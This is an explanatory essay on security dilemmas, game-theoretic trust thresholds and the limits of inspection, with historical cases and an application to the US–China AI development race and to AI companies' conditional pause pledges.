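# Information Sharing and Inspection as Remedies for Races Driven by Misread Intentions

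## Why fear of a rival's aims can start a race

In a security dilemma, steps that one side takes for its own safety make the other side less safe. Two states that both want only to keep what they have can arm against each other because neither can be sure whether the other's weapons are for defence or attack. Scholars of international relations have used the idea since about 1950 to explain arms races and some wars, and have more recently applied it to competition over artificial intelligence (AI).

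If two rivals race because each has misjudged what the other wants, better information might stop them. They could disclose what they are building, let each other's inspectors examine sites and records, or set up channels to warn each other about accidents. But if one of them does intend to exploit the other's restraint, accurate information will only confirm that the other has reason to race. Anyone who proposes such a remedy therefore needs to know how a race between two cautious parties can start.

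### Where the idea comes from

The political scientist John Herz coined the term "security dilemma". Herz (1950), in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma*, starts from anarchy, which in this field means only that groups live side by side with no authority above them. Each group has to worry that another will attack, dominate or destroy it, so it gathers power. The others see that power, feel less safe and prepare for the worst. Since no group ever feels entirely secure, they never stop gathering power, even if none of them has aggressive aims.

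The British historian Herbert Butterfield reached a similar idea at the same time. While a war lasts, people see only the enemy's sins. Long afterwards, according to Butterfield (1950), in *The Tragic Element in Modern International Conflict*, the historian often finds two sides that were each half right, one too wilful and the other too proud, set at cross-purposes by a "terrible predicament". He argued that ordinary greed and stubbornness are enough to produce a catastrophe, though he did not think the parties innocent.

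Butterfield saw no prospect that leaders and diplomats would overcome their mutual suspicion, but Herz disagreed, as Wheeler (2008) recounts in *'To put oneself into the other fellow's place'*. Butterfield's reason, as Acharya and Ramsay (2013) summarize it in *The Calculus of the Security Dilemma*, was that no leader can ever know what is in another leader's mind. If he was right, disclosure and inspection can do little about fear of a rival's aims.

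Robert Jervis, an American political scientist, worked out when the security dilemma arises and when it does not. A householder who fears burglars can put bars on the windows without alarming the neighbours. States mostly lack such options. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) points out that many of the means by which a state protects itself also threaten others. Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but a navy that size could also raid any coast and cut off any colony. When Germany began to build a powerful fleet before the First World War, the British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, told the king that a superior German fleet would allow the German army to conquer Britain, whereas no British naval victory could bring Britain "any nearer to Berlin". Jervis calls this position half correct. The German fleet was directed against Britain,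 but the British often overlooked what the Germans knew well, that Britain could take German colonies and trade hostage in every quarrel.

Jervis argues that the severity of the security dilemma depends on whether attack is easier than defence and whether outsiders can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. Where defence is easier and the two kinds of weapon can be told apart, a state can make itself safe without frightening its neighbours much. Where attack is easier, states with no wish to expand may have to behave like aggressors.

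### Preemption and prevention

Fear can push a state to move first in two ways. In preemption, the state acts because it expects the rival to attack very soon. In prevention, it acts because the rival will be stronger later, even if the rival plans no attack now.

In 1914, according to Jervis, both sides believed that whichever army moved first could advance far enough to disrupt the other's mobilisation, and each knew that the other believed this too. This put both armies under pressure to strike first. The two sides were just as hostile at sea, but their navies did not face this pressure because everyone understood that submarines, mines and coastal forts would defeat an attack on ships in port. Each navy therefore prepared to defend itself.

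Prevention concerns longer-term threats. Bismarck described preventive war as "committing suicide from fear of death", yet he also remarked that no government that thought war inevitable would be foolish enough to let the enemy choose the moment. Jervis traces the underlying worry to the fact that leaders who are content today may change their minds or be replaced, and cannot bind themselves or their successors.

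Information is more useful for discouraging preemptive attacks than preventive ones. A state that fears an attack next week may lose its reason to strike first if it can reliably see what its rival is doing now. Inspection cannot directly help a state that fears what its rival will want in ten years. Jervis concedes that even a perfect inspection system cannot guarantee that the other side will not develop aggressive aims later. But it can calm present worries and warn of coming danger, which may be enough to make cooperation bearable for now.

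### Security seekers, greedy actors and revisionists

A *security seeker* wants to keep what it has and would not exploit a rival's restraint if it felt safe. A *greedy actor* wants gains at a rival's expense for reasons other than safety, and would exploit restraint even if it felt perfectly safe.

A *revisionist aim*, meaning a wish to change the existing distribution of territory, power or rules, may come from greed or from fear, so it can't be used to identify a greedy actor. Jervis gives Japan's drive into China and Southeast Asia before the Second World War as a partial example of expansion driven by fear. A country that cannot supply its own industries wants to secure its wartime supplies, and controlling the source is one way to do that. Such expansion also leads to further expansion. The British statesman Arthur Balfour complained that every five years or so he discovered a new territory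 that Britain had to guard because it protected the gateways of India, and that those gateways kept moving further from India.

France in 1799 is a starker case. Its government, the Directory, sought no new conquests and wanted to protect the Republic and its existing satellite regimes in Holland, Switzerland and Italy. It attacked because it believed that only an offensive could break up the coalition against it. This was as bad for the states in the way as an invasion driven by greed, but the motive affected what might have prevented it. Jervis thinks France had to go to war unless its neighbours could offer it another route to safety, whereas a greedy France would have accepted such an offer and attacked anyway.

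The opposite mistake, taking an aggressive state for an insecure one, can be worse. British leaders in the 1930s believed Hitler had limited and legitimate grievances, partly because of how they understood the origins of the First World War. They chose a policy well suited to an insecure Germany, and Jervis concludes that it "helped destroy Europe". An arms buildup alone does not show whether a state is insecure or aggressive, since both kinds of state arm.

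### Two games that look alike

Game theory helps identify when fear alone can cause a race. Jervis borrows a story from the eighteenth-century philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau about hunters who can trap a stag only if all of them stay at their posts. Any hunter can instead leave to chase a rabbit, which he will certainly catch but likes less. In the arms version, each side most prefers mutual restraint, then racing while the other holds back, then a race by both, and last, holding back while the other races. A game with this ranking is called an *assurance game*, or stag hunt.

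The *prisoner's dilemma* has the same ranking except that the top two outcomes are swapped, so each side most prefers to race while the other holds back, and mutual restraint comes second. In an assurance game, a hunter who is certain that the others will stay has no reason to leave. In a prisoner's dilemma played once, certainty that the rival will show restraint doesn't help, because each side does better by racing whatever the rival does. Restraint becomes more likely if the game repeats indefinitely, and Jervis notes that each side would then give up its own power to defect if it could be sure that the other had also given up its power. Some writers use "security dilemma" for both games, which makes it easy to overestimate how many races better information could end.

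People can also turn an assurance game into something worse by forgetting one of the outcomes. Jervis found a 1903 British army memorandum about railways near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. Its author considered what would happen if only Britain built a line, if only Russia did, and if both did. If both built, each country would spend a good deal of money and gain nothing, but he thought that was much better than letting Russia build alone, so he recommended building. He never considered what would happen if neither did.

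### How much doubt restraint can survive

In *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding*, the economists Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2023) set out a standard model that quantifies this fear. Two players choose once, simultaneously, between restraint and racing. Each player has a hidden *type*, either security seeker or greedy, which the rival tries to infer. A greedy player always races. A security seeker's payoffs are as follows.

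| | Rival shows restraint | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Restraint | 1 | −l |
| Racing | g | 0 |

The number g is the first-mover advantage, the payoff from racing while the rival holds back. It is less than 1, so a security seeker prefers mutual restraint to exploiting the rival's restraint. If g were above 1, the table would describe a prisoner's dilemma. The number l is positive and measures how much worse it is to hold back alone than to race when the rival also races.

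Now let p be the probability that the rival is greedy, and assume that a security-seeking rival will show restraint. Restraint then brings 1 with probability 1 − p and −l with probability p. Racing brings g with probability 1 − p and 0 otherwise. So restraint is the better choice as long as

(1 − p) − pl ≥ (1 − p)g.

Moving the terms around gives (1 − p)(1 − g) ≥ pl, and solving for p gives

p ≤ (1 − g) / (1 − g + l).

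The right-hand side is the *trust threshold*, the highest probability of facing a greedy rival at which a security seeker will still choose restraint. It falls quickly, as a few values show.

| First-mover advantage g | Loss from holding back alone l | Trust threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 33% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 20% |
| 0.8 | 1 | 17% |
| 0.8 | 2 | 9% |
| 0.95 | 2 | 2.4% |

A security seeker can make two mistakes. It can race against a rival that would have held back, losing 1 − g, or hold back against a greedy rival, losing l. As the first-mover advantage grows, the loss from a needless race shrinks, because racing alone becomes nearly as good as peace, but the loss from misplaced trust stays the same. In the last row of the table, the loss is 0.05 from a needless race and 2 from misplaced trust, forty times as much. A security seeker in that row still likes peace best, but it will race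 even if it thinks the rival is almost certainly harmless.

The same formula shows which quantities a remedy could change. Honest disclosure can lower p if the rival believes it. Inspection can also lower l, because a state that learns early about a rival's breakout has time to respond and loses less. Jervis sees a similar benefit in splitting one large bargain into many small ones, so that a betrayal at any single step does little harm. Since the model measures g and l relative to the gap between peace and a race, making peace more valuable lowers both.

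The threshold assumes that a security-seeking rival shows restraint, but it might not. Racing by both sides is always an equilibrium of this game, meaning that neither side can do better by changing course alone. If each expects the other to race, each is right to race, even if p is zero. A p below the threshold therefore makes restraint possible but not certain. In the first row of the table, the threshold is one third. Suppose the rival is greedy with a probability of 20%, and a security-seeking rival would also race out of fear one time in four. The total chance that the rival races is then 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25, or 40%, and restraint is no longer the better choice.

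The players may also be unsure about g and l. Meserole (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Security Dilemma*, made this point about the United States and China before the current generation of AI systems. Nobody knew how armies would use AI-enabled weapons or how powerful AI would become. He compared this to the 1930s, when the major powers knew roughly what aircraft and mechanised artillery could do but not how anyone would use them in battle, until Germany overran Poland and France. Jervis observes that states usually calculate conservatively, so a government that cannot estimate the first-mover advantage is likely to assume it is large. The table shows how that assumption affects trust.

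The political scientists Acharya and Ramsay model two countries that each receive a slightly noisy reading of whether attack or defence has the advantage, and so of whether they are in a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game. A country with a low enough reading knows it is in a prisoner's dilemma, so it races. A country with a slightly higher reading may think peace is worth having, but it races too, because the roughly even chance that its rival got a lower reading and will race is too great a risk. A country with a still higher reading has the same worry about rivals just below it, and so on up the scale. Both countries therefore race whatever they observe, even when each is sure that the game is an assurance game and sure that the other is sure of it.

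In the simplest version of the model, the result holds only if the trust threshold is below one half, as it is in every row of the table above. Real governments do not reason through an endless ladder of beliefs, and Acharya and Ramsay offer the ladder as a metaphor for leaders' suspicions of one another. They take the result as support for "offensive realists" such as John Mearsheimer, who hold that fear can keep even security seekers from cooperating. "Defensive realists" such as Charles Glaser expect states that recognise each other as security seekers to cooperate without much difficulty. The model gives a reason to doubt that mutual recognition is enough, at least where the technology is murky and racing is not very costly.

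### Mistrust, misperception and misunderstanding

So far the problem has mostly been *mistrust*, which Acemoglu and Wolitzky define as doubt about a rival's preferences or capabilities. In their example, ancient Sparta could not be sure whether Athens's leaders wanted to dominate the Peloponnese, or how strong the Athenian navy was. They point out that mistrust often has historical causes. In Uganda, for instance, exposure to ethnic conflict in the early 2000s reduced people's general trust in others.

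*Misperception* means observing a rival's actions imperfectly. For example, a junior Athenian commander or an ally of Athens might act more aggressively than the leaders in Athens wanted, and Sparta might attribute the move to those leaders.

Misperception matters most when one side can watch the other before it chooses. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's second version of the model, one player moves, and the other sees the move and responds. If the second player always sees correctly, racing first no longer brings g, because the second player will race too. The first player's trust threshold becomes 1 / (1 + l). With g = 0.8 and l = 2, that is 33%, compared with only 9% when the players move simultaneously. This is a strong argument for letting rivals see each other's conduct.

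Errors reduce the gain. If the second player mistakes restraint for racing one time in ten, the first player's threshold drops to about 26%. Errors hurt the second player more. If it began with a 20% suspicion that the first player was greedy, one apparently hostile move raises that suspicion to about 71%, because a greedy player always races and a security seeker appears to race only a tenth of the time. The second player then races even though the first player's move was peaceful. When such errors recur over years, they can lock two security seekers into lasting conflict.

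Jervis adds that only a state that can absorb a first blow is free to wait and see what its rival does. During the American debate over a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, opponents thought the country was secure enough to survive a Soviet lead, while supporters thought a Soviet lead would bring near-certain catastrophe. The two sides disagreed about how much harm a Soviet lead would do, and better observation of Soviet laboratories would have been much more useful to the opponents, who thought the country could safely wait for the results.

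*Misunderstanding* is doubt about what the rival has seen or now believes. Acemoglu and Wolitzky illustrate it with Taiwan. When Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited the island in 2022, most Americans considered the trip consistent with the status quo, while China considered it a major escalation. The same year, the Chinese defence minister said that China would fight "to the very end" if Taiwan seceded. American officials took this as an escalation, but the Chinese maintain that he was restating existing policy. Inspectors could not have helped in either dispute, because both governments knew exactly what had happened but did not understand how their own conduct looked to the other side.

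## Judging whether misperception is driving a race

Rivals almost always get something wrong about each other, so finding an error does not prove that it caused the race. It helps to ask what each side believed about the other when it chose to race, what was true, and whether the side that was wrong would have behaved differently if it had known the truth. The last question is the hardest because it concerns events that never happened, but any remedy based on information depends on the answer. If a government would have built the weapon anyway, inspectors could have corrected its beliefs without changing what it did.

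It also helps to check that there is a race. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) uses the scholar Michael Wallace's definition of an arms race, in which two countries' military spending grows abnormally fast, by more than about 10% a year, because of their rivalry rather than unrelated domestic forces. The article cites an estimate that the United States spent $5 billion on military AI research in fiscal 2020, or 0.7% of its defence budget, and concludes that there was a security dilemma but no arms race. The spending figure is old, but Wallace's distinction between rivalry and domestic forces is still useful.

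### Five causes and what information can do about them

| Cause | What keeps the race going | What accurate information can do |
|---|---|---|
| Misread aims | A security seeker takes another security seeker for a greedy actor | End the race, if the rival believes it and the game is an assurance game |
| Misread capabilities | One side overestimates what the other has built or could soon build | Remove the reason to race, unless other reasons have taken over |
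| A real conflict of aims | At least one side wants gains at the other's expense | Confirm the fear |
| Inability to commit | Both sides know the facts, but neither can bind itself for the future | Little, unless it gives the other side time to respond to a breach |
| Domestic or commercial pressure | Armed services, companies or politicians gain from racing | Weaken one of their arguments |

Inability to commit is the least intuitive of these. The political scientist James Fearon set out the problem in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). War is costly, so there is usually some settlement that both sides should prefer to fighting. Suppose two states dispute land worth 100, the stronger would win a war 60% of the time, and fighting would cost each of them 15. The stronger state would expect 60 − 15 = 45 from war and the weaker 40 − 15 = 25, so any deal that gives the stronger state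 between 45 and 75 is better for both than war. They may still fight if they disagree about the odds, since each knows things about its own forces that the other doesn't and has a motive to exaggerate. Reliable information would help in that case.

Now suppose both know that the stronger state's chance of winning will rise to 95% next year, and that only the final division of the land matters. Next year the stronger state could get 80 by fighting, so it would accept no less, leaving the weaker with at most 20. The stronger state might sincerely promise not to use its new strength, but nothing would hold it to that promise. The weaker state can get 25 by fighting today, so it fights, even though neither side has misread anything. Robert Powell, in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), argued that large, rapid shifts in power cause many such failures to settle peacefully. A technology that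 might give its first owner military dominance could cause this kind of shift.

### The German bomb

The American atomic bomb project began out of fear of a German one. Chemists in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and physicists who had fled Hitler warned that Germany might build a weapon first. They judged Germany's aims correctly but overestimated its progress. In 1942 the German authorities decided against an industrial-scale bomb programme, and German physicists never got a reactor to sustain a chain reaction.

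The Americans found this out during the war. In late November 1944 the Alsos mission, a team that followed the Allied armies to investigate German science, found the papers of the physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker in Strasbourg. Its scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, concluded that Germany had no bomb and would not have one soon. By the end of April 1945 Alsos had also found the unfinished reactor. Germany surrendered on 8 May. The United States tested its first bomb on 16 July and dropped one on Hiroshima on 6 August.

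One scientist, Joseph Rotblat, left the Los Alamos laboratory in December 1944 because the German threat had gone. The project continued. American leaders now wanted the bomb to end the war with Japan, some valued it as leverage over the Soviet Union, and the government had spent most of the eventual $2 billion cost.

Misread capabilities help explain why the project started but not why it finished. The same information might have mattered much more in 1942, before the factories existed and the bomb had other uses. Anyone applying the three questions should ask them again at each stage of a race, because the reason for continuing may differ from the reason for starting.

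### The missile gap

The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October. American intelligence agencies estimated in 1958 that the Soviet Union could have 100 ICBMs by 1960 and 500 by 1961 or 1962. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged American fears by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 partly on the claim that the United States was falling behind.

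In September 1961, using photographs from the first spy satellites, the agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers, though only about four were in service.

| | ICBMs |
|---|---|
| 1958 forecast of the Soviet force in 1961 or 1962 | 500 |
| September 1961 estimate of the Soviet force | 10–25 launchers |
| Actual Soviet force in 1961 | about 4 |
| American force in 1967 | 1,054 |

The United States had begun expanding its missile programmes before the correction and kept expanding them afterwards. By 1967 it also had 656 missiles on submarines. In a speech that year, Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, attributed the expansion to uncertainty in 1961, when the Soviet Union had few missiles but had the factories to build many more, and American planners did not know whether it would. He said that with better information about Soviet plans, the United States would not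 have needed so large an arsenal. Satellites could count launchers, but they could not show how many more Soviet leaders would decide to build in later years.

Domestic pressure also played a part. The historian Arthur Schlesinger, who worked in Kennedy's White House, recalled that some staff thought the programme was larger than security required. McNamara had already turned down much bigger requests from the Air Force and did not think he could cut further and still get his budget through Congress.

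Accurate information disproved the missile gap but did not stop the build-up that the supposed gap had helped to justify. Satellite reconnaissance succeeded in showing how many missiles existed, and the case is often described as a triumph for it. But stopping the build-up would also have required evidence about future production or an enforceable limit on it.

### Is China racing for superintelligence?

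Many American officials and executives describe AI development as a race with China to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do most intellectual work at least as well as people, or superintelligence, which would far exceed them. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) collect several examples in *Against racing to AGI*. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, and the White House put "Winning the Race" in the title of its 2025 AI plan.

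Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, argues that the strong version of this belief is wrong. In a 2025 critique that *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes at length, he says that a race needs at least two competitors trying to win, and that almost nobody outside the West describes AI as a race for global dominance. The companies that promote this account often stand to benefit from it. In *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence*, he says that American companies are racing to AGI but China is not.

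Chinese policy documents give this view some support. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive national AI strategy, does not mention AGI or superintelligence and concentrates on spreading AI through industry. The five-year plan released in March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths" for general AI. China's main economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine and electricity, which suggests that the government does not expect one decisive invention.

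Company statements suggest otherwise. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reports that the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI, and that Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has announced a roadmap to superintelligence backed by more than $53 billion. A government could also keep an AGI programme out of its published plans.

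A government's actions are better evidence here than its statements. An article in Transformer points out that Beijing has made no concerted effort to centralise computing power, which a serious state project would need. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the data centres for such a project would be too large to hide. If so, their absence is some evidence that no such project exists. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) also concludes that China does not appear to be racing, at least in public. Its judgement and the Transformer article's are not wholly independent, since both draw on a paper that the article's author wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh.

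China has fewer advanced chips than the United States, which makes its intentions harder to judge. Spreading useful AI through factories suits a country in that position, whatever its leaders would prefer to do. China's present conduct is therefore decent evidence that it is not running a crash programme, but much weaker evidence of what it would do with more chips.

Whether learning the truth about China's intentions would change American conduct depends on what American officials are worried about. Transformer traces the Biden administration's chip controls partly to a fear that China might reach AGI first and gain irreversible dominance. Officials with that fear might have chosen differently if they had been sure that China was not trying. Several of Donald Trump's advisers do not expect AGI soon, and to them winning means that the world runs on American technology. Learning that China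 has no AGI programme would not affect that contest over market share. The Trump administration has loosened controls on some powerful chips, which Rendall and colleagues take as a sign that even the United States is not racing consistently.

Correcting misperceptions about China would not remove the commercial pressure to race. Transformer reports that Sam Altman, now head of OpenAI, told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his organisation needed billions in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that a Californian bill requiring safety tests would let China take the lead. Better evidence about China would make such arguments less persuasive, but OpenAI, Google and Anthropic would still be competing with one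 another.

The questions apply to Beijing as well. The American plan of 2025 begins with the claim that the United States is in a race for "global dominance" in AI. At a conference in Shanghai that summer, a Chinese participant said this wording made it harder for people in China to argue for safety rules. A Chinese official who fears American dominance may have read the plan correctly. More openness about the same aims would not reassure him, but evidence that American policy is less focused on dominance than the plan suggests might do so.

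### Anthropic's conditional restraint

In February 2026, the AI developer Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. According to the news outlet Semafor, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

The change rests on the belief that competitors would keep going if Anthropic stopped. That belief was probably right. No rule obliged them to stop, and in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage writes that companies are already cutting corners on safety under competitive pressure. So this does not look like a plain case of misperception, but it could still be an assurance problem if each company would prefer to pause as long as the others did.

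But a condition about having a lead works differently from a condition about what rivals do. Suppose three companies are level, and each would prefer that all three paused. If each will pause only when it has a lead, none of them pauses, even if all three know exactly what the others want. They can stop together if each is willing to pause when the others do and can check that they have. Under a lead-based rule, information about capabilities can also either encourage or discourage a pause, because a company that finds it is well ahead has reason to pause, while one that finds a rival close behind need not.

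The policy change does not show whether Anthropic acted out of fear of less careful rivals or concern for its revenue, since either motive could lead a company to adopt the same wording.

### Which game describes the AI race?

Proof of a rival's restraint could end the AI race if the race is an assurance game, which Katzke and Futerman call a trust dilemma, but not if it is a prisoner's dilemma.

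In a RAND report, *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) present a model in which either game can arise. Two countries choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that neglects safety. The first to develop AGI receives A and the other receives B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of coming first. If only one accelerates, the slower country comes first with a probability x below one half. If either accelerates, both lose c, which represents the danger of accidents, misuse or war.

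Accelerating alone therefore raises a country's chance of coming first by 0.5 − x, and each unit of that chance is worth A − B. Call this benefit k:

k = (0.5 − x)(A − B).

A side that accelerates while its rival keeps to the baseline gains k and loses c. If k is larger than c, accelerating is better whatever the rival does, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If c is larger, it is an assurance game. For example, if A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.3, then k is 0.2 × 80 = 16.

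| One country's payoff | Cost c = 10 | Cost c = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep to the baseline | 60 | 60 |
| It accelerates alone | 66 | 46 |
| Both accelerate | 50 | 30 |
| It keeps to the baseline alone | 34 | 14 |

Accelerating alone is the best outcome when the cost is 10, but mutual restraint is best when the cost is 30. Each country's character and honesty are the same in both columns.

Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries have the same information, so their model has no room for mistrust. The comparison behind the trust threshold supplies it. If q is the probability that the rival accelerates, restraint gains c − k when the rival also holds back and loses k when it doesn't, so it is the better choice as long as

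q ≤ 1 − k/c.

With k at 16 and c at 30, a country can tolerate a 47% chance that its rival will accelerate. If c rises to 160, the country can tolerate a 90% chance.

Abraham and colleagues also let the game repeat until AGI arrives. Restraint can then survive in what would otherwise be a prisoner's dilemma, as long as ordinary AI progress yields more at the baseline pace and AGI is unlikely to arrive in any one round. With c at 10 and a 10% chance of AGI per round, the baseline has to yield only about 0.7 more per round than accelerating alone. With a 50% chance, it has to yield 6 more. Countries can also threaten to accelerate if the other does, but only if they can detect cheating, so inspection has some value even in a prisoner's dilemma. It loses that value as AGI gets close, because fewer rounds remain in which to punish cheating.

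#### The case for a trust dilemma

Katzke and Futerman argue that anyone who thinks the race is worth running should also consider it a trust dilemma. People who want the United States to race usually assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. If so, a rival would have reason to attack the project before it finished, losing control of the system would be catastrophic, and whoever controlled it could overpower their own country's institutions. Even a country that won the race alone would therefore be worse off than under mutual restraint.

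In Katzke and Futerman's illustrative payoffs, a country gets 10 if both sides hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if it holds back alone. With these numbers, a country should hold back even if it thinks there is an 88% chance that its rival will race. This is why Katzke and Futerman say that verification could be "far from perfect" and still work.

Another example in the same paper is much less encouraging. The United States thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control. It also thinks there is a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States does not, which it considers as bad as losing control. It therefore races, and would hold back only if it put the chance of a Chinese project below 10%. This is still a trust dilemma, because the United States would hold back if it were certain that China would too. But trust dilemmas can differ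 in how much inspection they need. The United States can tolerate only 10% doubt here, compared with 89% in the earlier example, so verification would have to be very reliable.

Katzke and Futerman also assume that states mainly want to survive. A greedy government, or one that does not believe in the danger of losing control, may prefer to race while its rival holds back. Telling it that its rival is peaceful would only make the race look easier.

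#### When a moratorium pays

Roussel and colleagues, in a preprint from May 2026, ask how bad uncontrolled superintelligence would have to be before a self-interested country would pause. They measure how bad a catastrophe is relative to the value of a safe win, which they set at 1. In their model, a country that races and wins has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, while a country that pauses and wins causes none. Pausing here is closer to slow, careful development than to a ban, since a country that pauses can still win.

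The results depend on the winner's advantage, which is 1 if the winner takes everything, and on *decisiveness*, which is how strongly a small lead in performance raises the probability of winning. The formulas give these thresholds for two countries that start level.

| Winner's advantage | Decisiveness | Pause if the rival pauses | Pause even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | High | Cost above 1.6 | Cost above 8.9 |
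| 1 | Lower | Cost above 0.8 | Cost above 2.2 |
| 0.7 | High | Cost above 0.8 | Cost above 5.9 |

In the first row, a country that puts the harm at 1 races whatever its rival does, and one that puts it at 5 pauses if it trusts its rival to pause. At 10, it pauses whatever the rival does. This last case cannot arise in the model by Abraham and colleagues, where the full harm falls on everyone as soon as either country accelerates, so a country facing a racing rival avoids no danger by pausing. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, the danger depends on who wins. Pausing while its rival races cuts a country's chance of winning from 50% to 18%, but it also reduces the chance of catastrophe from 15% to about 12%. If catastrophe is bad enough, that small reduction outweighs the lower chance of winning.

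An unequal race can go wrong even when both sides know everything. Suppose decisiveness is high, the winner takes everything, and one country is far enough ahead to win 88% of the time if both chose the same policy. If both put the cost at 2, the leader will pause and the laggard will race, because cutting corners is its only good chance of catching up. Inspecting the laggard, however closely, would only confirm to the leader that the laggard was racing.

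#### The assumption that divides them

These works differ mostly on whether, for a country that races, the danger it creates outweighs the extra chance of winning. Katzke and Futerman consider the danger far greater. Abraham and colleagues leave the question open, despite their paper's title, and Roussel and colleagues calculate the point at which one starts to outweigh the other.

Governments have to estimate both quantities and may get them wrong. The prize may be smaller than it looks. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon argues that AGI would not let a state disarm a well-prepared nuclear rival, which would remove much of the supposed military advantage. In the same volume, the defence analyst Karl Mueller points out that leaders act on what they believe about the technology, so a false belief that a rival is close to being able to disarm them could still provoke an attack.

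Roussel and colleagues think governments are coming to see the danger as greater. They cite open letters, opinion polls, the declaration on AI risks that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in 2023, and President Biden's executive order on AI safety from the same year. Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office, and Rendall and colleagues find that his administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would be under control. The polls measure the views of the public, which does not choose the pace of development.

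If a race is run only once and a government believes the prize outweighs the danger, proof that its rival is holding back gives it no reason to slow down. Evidence that the technology is more dangerous, or the prize smaller, than it had thought might give it one. Inspecting the rival becomes useful once both governments accept that evidence and each knows that the other does.

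## Inferring a rival's aims from its conduct

Even when two governments agree that a race would be worse than mutual restraint, each must still judge whether the other is a security seeker or a greedy actor. They do this mostly from conduct, such as what the rival builds, where it deploys it and which advantages it leaves unused. Conduct distinguishes the two types only when they would act differently, and both often arm.

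### How much a build-up reveals

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, can be used to calculate how much a government learns about a rival's aims from seeing it build up its forces. Suppose the government thinks its rival is equally likely to be greedy or a security seeker, and that a greedy rival would build up with probability 0.9 and a frightened security seeker with probability 0.7. Out of 200 such rivals, 100 of each type, 90 greedy ones and 70 security seekers would build up. Seeing a build-up therefore raises the probability that the rival is greedy only from 50% to 56%, or 90 out of 160.

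More generally, let p be the probability of greed before the observation, and let G and S be the probabilities that a greedy rival and a security seeker would act as observed. The new probability of greed is

pG / (pG + (1 − p)S).

The ratio of G to S determines how much a rival's choice of weapons reveals about its aims. If weapons for attack look different from weapons for defence, security seekers can mostly avoid offensive ones. In the second row of the table, the assumed probability that they choose offensive weapons is only 0.2.

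| Greedy rival builds | Security seeker builds | Chance of greed after a build-up | Chance of greed after restraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.7 | 56% | 25% |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 82% | 11% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | Never observed |

In the last row both types always build, so the government learns nothing from a build-up, however good its satellites are. In the first row, the government learns much more from restraint than from a build-up, because only one greedy rival in ten holds back.

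The government has to supply G and S itself, from history or a theory of how states behave. Two officials can look at the same photograph, reason correctly and still disagree because they started with different ideas of what a frightened state would do.

### Suspicion without bias

Scholars have often blamed psychological bias when two states arm and grow more suspicious of each other. In *Game Theory and the Spiral Model*, Kydd (1997) showed that this can also happen between rational states.

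In Kydd's model, each state may be greedy or a security seeker, and each privately gathers imperfect intelligence about the other. As a result, some security seekers start out trusting and others fearful, and neither side knows what the other has concluded. The states then choose whether to build arms, and they can attack before or after learning from each other's choice. In the version that produces a spiral, trusting security seekers hold back while fearful ones build. A state that sees its rival build can therefore infer that the rival is either a fearful security seeker or greedy, and greed is now more likely than before.

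The 0.7 in the first row of the table could stand for the share of security seekers that are frightened enough to build. A small rise in suspicion can matter if a state is close to its trust threshold. With a first-mover advantage of 0.5 and a loss of 1 from holding back alone, the threshold was 33%. A security seeker that initially saw a 30% chance that its rival was greedy would raise that estimate to about 36% after seeing a build-up. It would then race, even if it expected a merely frightened rival to stop building, and its own build-up would frighten the rival in the same way.

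Kydd also asks when a security seeker can avoid this by not building arms. Weak states, and states for which arms races and wars are very costly, are especially likely to hold back to show that they mean no harm.

A build-up can be evidence of fear rather than greed. Fearon (2011), in *Arming and Arms Races*, models a security seeker facing a greedy state and finds that the security seeker arms more on average, because it needs weapons to deter an attack, while the greedy state has no reason to pay for a large army it will never get to use. If, for example, greedy states built up 60% of the time and security seekers 80%, a build-up would lower the probability that a state is greedy from 50% to 43%. Fearon's two states already know each other's aims, so the model does not describe how they would learn them, but it is a good reason not to assume that the more heavily armed state is the greedier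 one.

The size of an arsenal is also a poor guide to a state's aims unless the observer understands the technology. In another version of Fearon's model, two identical states keep building until neither could win a war by adding one more unit while the other added none. If an attacker needs three times the defender's forces to win, each state stops after one unit. If it needs only 1.1 times as many, each builds eleven. The states have the same aims in both cases, and they build more in the second only because a smaller lead is enough to win.

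### When weapons reveal motives

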